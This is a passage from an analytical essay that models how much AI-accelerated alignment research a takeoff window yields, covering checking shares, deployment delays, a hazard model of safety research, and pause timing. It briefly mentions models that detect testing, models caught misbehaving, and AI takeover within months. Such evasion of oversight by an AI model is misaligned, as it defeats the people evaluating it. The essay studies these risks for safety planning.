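That total assumes alignment research speeds up by the full labor multiplier. If the checking share is 20% and the multiplier of 2 to 30 applies only to the rest of the work, the formula for the checking share reduces 2 to 1.7 and 30 to 4.4. The first month then yields 146 researcher-years and the last month 364.

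| Months | Multiplier at the end | Researcher-years, equal multipliers | Researcher-years, 20% checking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3.1 | 630 | 480 |
| 4–6 | 4.9 | 990 | 620 |
| 7–9 | 7.7 | 1,560 | 760 |
| 10–12 | 12.2 | 2,450 | 880 |
| 13–15 | 19.1 | 3,840 | 990 |
| 16–18 | 30.0 | 6,040 | 1,070 |
| **Total** | | **15,500** | **4,800** |

With equal multipliers, 39% of the labor falls in the last three months. With the checking share, 22% does, not much more than the 17% an even spread would give. Total labor in both cases scales with the number of researchers, so Olson's 373 safety staff would do about 5,800 researcher-years with equal multipliers and 1,800 with the checking share.

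### When months are worth more than speed

If the multiplier were twice as high throughout, rising from 4 to 60, the total with equal multipliers would double to 31,000. With a checking share of 20%, the total would rise only from 4,800 to 5,800. Doubling the window to 36 months, with the same rise in the multiplier spread over it, would double both totals.

The harder the checking is, the more calendar months matter. With a 20% checking share, AI that is twice as good at everything else adds as much labor as extending the window by 3.6 months, compared with 18 months when there is no checking limit.

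| Checking share | Researcher-years | Share in the last three months | Gain from doubling the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15,500 | 39% | 100% |
| 5% | 9,400 | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 26% | 32% |
| 20% | 4,800 | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 2,600 | 19% | 7% |

Even a 5% checking share cuts the total by 39%, because checking slows the fastest months most.

Accounting for checking can reverse the comparison between fast and slow takeoffs. In *AI 2027*'s first step, the progress multiplier rises from 5 to 25 in 4.8 months. If labor and compute count equally, the labor multiplier rises from 25 to 625, and 1,000 researchers would get about 50,000 researcher-years of work done. That is three times as much as in the 18-month example, in about a quarter of the time. With a checking share of 20%, they would get only about 1,900 done, well under half of the 4,800 in the 18-month example. Someone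 who ignores checking could conclude that a fast takeoff is good for alignment because it brings so much labor.

Checking also affects when to slow down. Suppose a company can hold AI at its current level for three months. With equal multipliers, a pause at the end of the window yields 15 times as much labor as one at the beginning, since the multiplier is 30 instead of 2. This is a strong reason to wait until AI is as capable as the company dares to let it get. With a 20% checking share, the later pause yields only 2.6 times as much. Pausing earlier then gives up much less labor, and the AI doing the work is less dangerous.

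### If the multiplier rises differently

A steady percentage rise over time is only one way to get from 2 to 30. In *AI 2027*'s method, the percentage rise is steady per unit of progress. Because progress speeds up, more of the rise comes at the end.

| How the labor multiplier gets from 2 to 30 | Equal multipliers | 20% checking share |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every month | 24,000 | 5,600 |
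| By the same percentage every month | 15,500 | 4,800 |
| As in *AI 2027*, if labor and compute count equally | 11,600 | 4,300 |
| Stays at 2 for 15 months, then jumps to 30 | 10,000 | 3,200 |

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts the rise for coding, using a simple model in which the speedup from AI, minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI gave software engineers a 2x speedup in August 2026, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20x. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the growth rate may still be about right.

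On these numbers, the multiplier would reach only 13 after 18 months and would need about 21 months to reach 20. Applying this curve to alignment researchers gives 8,200 researcher-years with equal multipliers, which is 47% below the matching figure in the original example, and 4,000 with a 20% checking share, which is 16% below. The curve covers only coding, so a curve for the whole job would probably be lower.

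The estimate with checking therefore depends fairly little on what happens to the multiplier, the quantity forecasters argue about most. It depends much more on the checking share. Raising that share from 10% to 50% lowers the total from 7,000 to 2,600.

### If danger comes early

The most productive months are also the most likely to be missing from the window, because AI that multiplies research labor by 30 is more likely to be dangerous than AI that multiplies it by 5.

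| The window ends after | Equal multipliers | 20% checking share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15,500 | 4,800 |
| 15 months | 9,500 | 3,700 |
| 12 months | 5,600 | 2,700 |
| 6 months | 1,600 | 1,100 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If a window starting today were that short and the multiplier followed the same path, total labor would be lower than in the full example, by 64% to 90% with equal multipliers and by 43% to 77% with the checking share.

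A plan that counts on 15,500 researcher-years therefore requires the company to keep using AI for the last few months before it becomes dangerous, and to know when to stop. Stopping three months too early would lose 6,000 researcher-years, while stopping three months too late would mean the company had spent that time relying on AI that could cause a catastrophe.

### If alignment researchers get new models late

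Companies may test a new model before letting staff use it, or give it to capabilities researchers first. If alignment researchers always work with models that are a few months old, their multiplier lags by the same number of months. The table assumes that the multiplier was already rising at the same rate before the window began, and that it never falls below 1.

| Delay | Equal multipliers | 20% checking share |
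|---|---|---|
| None | 15,500 | 4,800 |
| 14 days | 14,500 | 4,700 |
| 2 months | 11,500 | 4,300 |
| 3 months | 9,900 | 4,100 |
| 9 months | 4,100 | 2,700 |

These delays are close to current proposals. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting at 10 days and possibly going up to 90. The AI Futures Project has raised the idea of allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI R&D.

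Waiting periods also lengthen the window, because they slow capabilities research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

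The effect of such a rule on alignment labor depends on whether it exempts alignment research. Suppose a 60-day wait stretches the 18-month window evenly to 21.5 months. If alignment researchers can use new models at once, the total rises to 18,500 with equal multipliers and to 5,700 with a 20% checking share. If they also have to wait, the total falls to 14,400 with equal multipliers but still rises to 5,300 with a 20% checking share.

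Amodei's version restricts only the use of new models to improve capabilities, so alignment researchers could start using them immediately. annawang's version allows only safety testing during the wait, which would probably exclude most alignment research. However, companies could use an exemption for alignment research to get around the rule.

Pausing one activity may lengthen the window very little. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but its other research continues. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the model behind that estimate probably understates the effect slightly. In the worked example, three extra days add about 85 researcher-years with equal multipliers and about 26 with the checking share. Counting the pause as six extra weeks would overstate both figures by a factor of about 14.

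### Questions for a published estimate

Anyone who reads that AI will supply so many researcher-years of alignment work can ask:

- What ends the window, and why would AI not be dangerous before then?
- Did the forecaster estimate the window's length directly, or subtract one median date from another?
- Is the multiplier for progress or for labor?
- Does the total add up a rising multiplier, and how much of it falls in the last three months?
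- Does the multiplier come from alignment research, and what checking share does it imply?
- If the estimate counts AI copies, what is the parallel discount?
- How old are the models that alignment researchers will be using?
- How much does the total change if the multiplier doubles, and how much if the window does?

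## How much protection the labor buys

In the worked example, alignment researchers get 15,500 researcher-years of work done in 18 months, or 4,800 with a 20% checking share. We can't tell from either total whether they solve alignment, because nobody knows how much labor that takes.

Guesses about how much protection the labor provides are extremely far apart. For illustration, Soares supposed 1,000 researcher-years. In 2025, another safety researcher guessed that most of the risk would be gone after 100,000 AI copies, all able to take over safety research from people, had each worked for 20 years. That is 2 million years of work, and 15,500 years is less than 1% of it. The same researcher had earlier used a million copies working for 100 years each as an example, and considered the 50-fold difference within the margin of error.

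The amount of labor required also grows as models become more capable, so what would have been enough for this year's models may be too little for next year's. A method that keeps a coding agent honest may fail on a model that can tell when people are testing it, and a more capable model can do more damage if the method fails.

### Measuring research by the hazard it removes

One way around this problem is to ask how much each month of research lowers the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) measures safety research by its effect on the hazard, which is the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI in a given month if they haven't already.

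The model covers the takeoff from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge:

**knowledge gained per month = p × y**

Here *p* is safety productivity, or how much protection a month of research buys when safety gets its usual 5% of compute. The learning multiplier *y* is 1 at that share and rises if safety gets more. Knowledge then lowers the hazard:

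**hazard per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)**

In this formula, *h* is the danger from using the current model, *k* is the danger from each step up to a stronger model, *v* is how fast capabilities improve, and *S* is all the safety knowledge accumulated so far. Both *h* and *k* rise with capability. Slowing down lowers *v*, but the company spends more months exposed to *h*.

Gan's value for *p* is about 0.086. One month of research at the usual share therefore multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.086), or 0.917, an 8.3% reduction. Halving the later hazard takes about eight months.

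Extra compute speeds this up less than one might expect. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from the models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

**y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share / 5%)**

Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, raises learning only 2.74-fold. A 25% share, the minimum the AI Futures Project has proposed, raises learning 1.62-fold. Over the full range, the formula works like a parallel discount with an exponent of about 0.34, which is harsher than most forecasters assume. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

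In the model, at full speed and without any safety knowledge, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold over the 18 months. Research at the usual share divides the final hazard by 4.7, so the hazard still rises about 250-fold. A single month at that final level would carry a 70% risk of catastrophe. To keep the hazard at its starting level, the company would need almost seven years' worth of research at the usual share, or 30 months' worth with all its compute on safety.

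### Where the 8.3% comes from

Nobody has measured safety productivity, so Gan inferred it from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing down American companies. The AI Futures Project put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% in a full-speed takeoff. It judged that regulation could cut this to around 40% without letting China get ahead, if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. It gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain.

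To get a productivity figure out of them, Gan has to decide what the regulation amounts to. Gan treats it as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stands still and safety research continues at its usual share. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Turn each probability into a cumulative hazard *H*, the sum of the hazard over all months, using risk = 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk corresponds to 1.386 and a 40% risk to 0.511.
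2. Subtract 0.018 for the danger of keeping the initial model in use during the pause. That leaves 0.493 for the takeoff itself.
3. Find the knowledge that would lower 1.386 to 0.493. The ratio is 0.356, which equals e^(−1.033), so the pause has to produce 1.033 units.
4. Divide by 12 months to get 0.086 per month.

The 8.3% is therefore an implication of the two judgments and of Gan's reading of them. Repeating the calculation with other guesses for the risk under regulation gives quite different results:

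| Risk with regulation | Later hazard removed per month | Months of research to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.6% | 5 |
| 40% (Gan) | 8.3% | 8 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 12 |
| 60% | 3.6% | 19 |

Few people could say confidently whether such a regime would bring the risk to 40% or 60%, but the choice between those figures changes safety productivity by more than a factor of two.

Treating the regulation as a pause also attributes the whole drop in risk from 75% to 40% to research. The AI Futures Project expects risk caps to work partly in other ways, such as pushing companies to withdraw a model they catch misbehaving or to use safer but more expensive designs. If these measures account for some of the drop, research is less productive than Gan's figure implies. But some of the extra time would probably come late in takeoff, when there is less danger left to prevent, so research would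 have to be more productive than the figure implies to bring the risk down to 40%.

Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, far below the 75%. But Gan finds that a lower risk leaves the time requirements unchanged, as long as the risk under regulation and the hazard people are willing to accept fall in proportion.

### If safety research is half as productive

Suppose a government requires that the total hazard never exceed 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. This is Gan's main example. Without any safety knowledge, simply having the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Closing that gap takes 4.05 units of knowledge, which is nearly six halvings. Even with all compute on safety the whole time, this takes

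**minimum time = 4.05 / (p × 2.74)**

or 17.2 months at Gan's value of *p*. Halving safety productivity doubles the minimum to 34.4 months.

Gan allows 30 months: 18 for the takeoff at full speed, and 12 more because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

| Safety productivity, relative to Gan's value | Minimum time to meet the limit | Possible within 30 months? |
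|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, with one known plan |
| 57% | 30 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

In the drastic plan that works at 69%, the company spends a year only on safety research, then goes through takeoff at the normal speed, one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it, and safety gets the rest. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, or 2% if safety productivity is instead at Gan's value.

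Gan also simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay under the limit and moves the freed compute into safety. Its longest delay in reaching any capability level is 12 months at Gan's value for research productivity, 25 months at half that value and 52 months at a quarter. These figures assume that a full-speed takeoff still carries a 75% risk when research is less productive. If the models are instead as dangerous as before and research is half as productive, full-speed risk rises to 93.5% and the longest delay is almost 33 months.

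If safety research achieves nothing, extra months can do harm, because the company keeps dangerous models in use for longer. In that case, restricting the compute for capabilities research so that takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

### Putting a price on a halving

Gan counts months at a given share of compute, not researcher-years. But the takeoff in the model lasts 18 months, the same as the window in the worked example, so the two can be combined. Eighteen months at the usual share produce 1.55 units of knowledge, or 2.2 halvings. If that takes 15,500 researcher-years, each halving takes about 6,900; if it takes 4,800, each halving takes about 2,100. Neither figure is reliable, but relating an estimate of alignment labor to risk requires some such number.

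Gan's main version assumes that a month of research at the usual share provides the same protection throughout takeoff. In the worked example with equal multipliers, monthly labor rises from 180 researcher-years in the first month to 2,320 in the last. Under Gan's assumption, a researcher-year in the last month would therefore provide only a thirteenth as much protection as one in the first. With a 20% checking share, labor rises only 2.5-fold, so protection per researcher-year would fall much less.

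Each additional unit of labor plausibly adds somewhat less protection than the one before, since researchers tend to solve easier problems first and later AI systems are harder to align. But if protection rises in proportion to labor, the takeoff model undervalues the last few months.

This affects when to slow down. Counting labor favors a late pause. The AI Futures Project also prefers one, because smarter AIs make the time more valuable and going too fast is riskier then. Gan's main version favors an early pause, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows and the first models are fairly safe to keep in use during research. In that version, an extra month at the start removes about 8% of the cumulative hazard, but after month 15.9, an extra month at the usual share adds more danger than it removes.

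Gan tested whether starting at once remains best for a 12-month pause that moves compute from capabilities research into safety. It does if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also stops working on the strongest models, the best start moves to month 9, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once. The worked example gives close to a threefold rise when it includes the checking share. Without that share, it gives a 13-fold rise, which is far outside the range Gan tested and would make a better case for waiting.

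The model also has no value of *p* at which safety knowledge raises the hazard, although an undetected error in a safety case could do so.

### Who gives up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to ask whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the main case, customers may lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally get during takeoff.

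That is enough to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% throughout the takeoff, which lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending most of the extra compute early lowers the risk to 51% with the same loss to customers. Under the best such plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by about month 15. Customers lose little by giving up compute early because the models are not yet very good, and the knowledge gained then protects nearly the whole takeoff. Capabilities arrive on schedule, so the reduction in risk requires no extra months.

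Taking safety compute from capabilities research removes about 25% more hazard per unit than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives knowledge more time to build up. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends mainly on how much of the compute customers could use once takeoff is over. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, delay loses so much value that the safety compute should come from customers. Otherwise, some of it should come from capabilities research.

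The answer also changes if capabilities research initially takes more than about 64% of compute, since each cut then causes less delay. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower. Gan also cites Anthropic's figure that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research takes two-thirds of all compute, that is about 4% of the total, close to the 5% in the model.

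The productivity of safety research matters little when choosing among fixed ways of splitting the compute. Across ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, a split chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best split on the same list. The exceptions were versions in which safety research also advances capabilities. A government could therefore set a sensible safety share without knowing how productive the research is, but it could not promise that the risk would stay below a given level.

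### Labor for capabilities and labor for alignment

Gan fixes the length of a full-speed takeoff in advance. But AI becomes dangerous after a certain amount of capabilities research, not after a certain number of months. If AI does the research and the company always gives alignment the same share of the labor, then

**alignment labor = capabilities labor × alignment's share / (1 − alignment's share)**

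At a 5% share, alignment gets one researcher-year for every 19 that go into capabilities. The alignment labor available before AI becomes dangerous therefore depends on how much capabilities work it takes to reach that point.

Suppose that AI supplies 100,000 researcher-years of work a month, 5% of it for alignment, and that alignment needs 10,000 researcher-years in total.

| | Capabilities need little labor | Capabilities need much labor |
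|---|---|---|
| Capabilities labor to reach the danger level | 19,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Time this takes | 6 days | 20 months |
| Alignment labor by then | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Compared with the 10,000 that alignment needs | One-tenth | Ten times |
| Alignment share that would be just enough | 34% | 0.5% |

A faster AI workforce changes neither outcome. If the copies worked ten times as fast, the 20 months would shrink to two, and alignment would still get 100,000 researcher-years. The outcomes depend on the ratio between the labor needed to take capabilities from one level to the next and the labor needed to keep the next level safe, not on the length of the window or the speedup.

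Anything that speeds up both fields equally therefore cancels out, so only factors that favor one field change the result. A high checking share hurts alignment, but a compute shortage may help it by giving alignment labor time to build up.

The researcher who guessed 2 million years of AI work tried a comparison of this kind, assuming a 5% share and AIs trustworthy enough to do the research unsupervised. At 40 times human speed, each copy would take six months to do its 20 years of work. The researcher thought it 65% likely that, within those six months, capabilities would pass the level where alignment had to be ready. But the copies would get faster along the way. If they spent a third of the time at the original speed, a third at 3 times that speed and a third at 10 times, the 20 years of work would take between five and six weeks. The researcher's final estimate was perhaps an 80% chance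 that alignment would keep up, though the researcher described the modeling as badly oversimplified.

The amounts of labor that capabilities and alignment need are probably correlated. If small experiments and theory turn out to be poor guides to how large models behave, both fields will need more labor for each advance. Takeoff would then be slow, but alignment would also be hard. In the table, if alignment's need rose 100-fold along with that of capabilities, alignment would have a tenth of the labor it needs in both cases, so the slower takeoff would not help. But if intelligence has a simple core that researchers can find mostly by thinking, capabilities could need little labor while alignment still needs a lot.

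### Two readings of the same months

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used them for alignment. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not really act as agents or deceive anyone, and compares learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, in Amodei's view, can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. This implies that safety productivity has risen, but Amodei doesn't say by how much.

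Amodei (2026) went further in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism without arguing for it.

Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, the group does not believe the field is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

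That allowance shows that the two sides disagree about the last step of the conversion, from labor to protection. They could still disagree even if they agreed on the length of the window, the labor multiplier and the total in researcher-years.

Some of the dispute is about how much protection is enough. The AI Futures Project also thinks that a year, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially. Lengthening the pause in Gan's calculation shows to what extent both views can be true. The table assumes a starting risk of 75% and keeps safety at its usual share of compute.

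| Length of pause | Half of Gan's productivity | Gan's value | Twice Gan's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 57% | 40% | 17% |
| 2 years | 41% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 3 years | 29% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 14% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

At Gan's value, two years cut the risk from 75% to 18%. This fits Amodei's September claim of a greatly reduced risk, but few people would call 18% very small. Getting to 3.4% takes five years, which fits Lifland's answer. For two years to be enough, the productivity of safety research would have to be about twice Gan's value, or safety would need a much larger share of compute. The later rows are probably optimistic, since they assume that research on the same models would be as useful in the fifth year as in the first.

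Even the lowest of these risks is far above what other industries accept. The AI Futures Project calls its own example limit, a 1% risk per month for each company, enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

How much protection the labor provides affects what a government should do. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, so a slowdown by American companies alone could gain about a year, but not five. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This political disagreement would matter less if both expected a year or two of research to be enough.

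Better estimates of the labor multiplier would not be enough to determine how much protection the labor provides. Doubling the multiplier would have the same effect as doubling safety productivity only if labor also doubled and protection rose in proportion to labor. When results are hard to check, labor rises by much less than the multiplier does.
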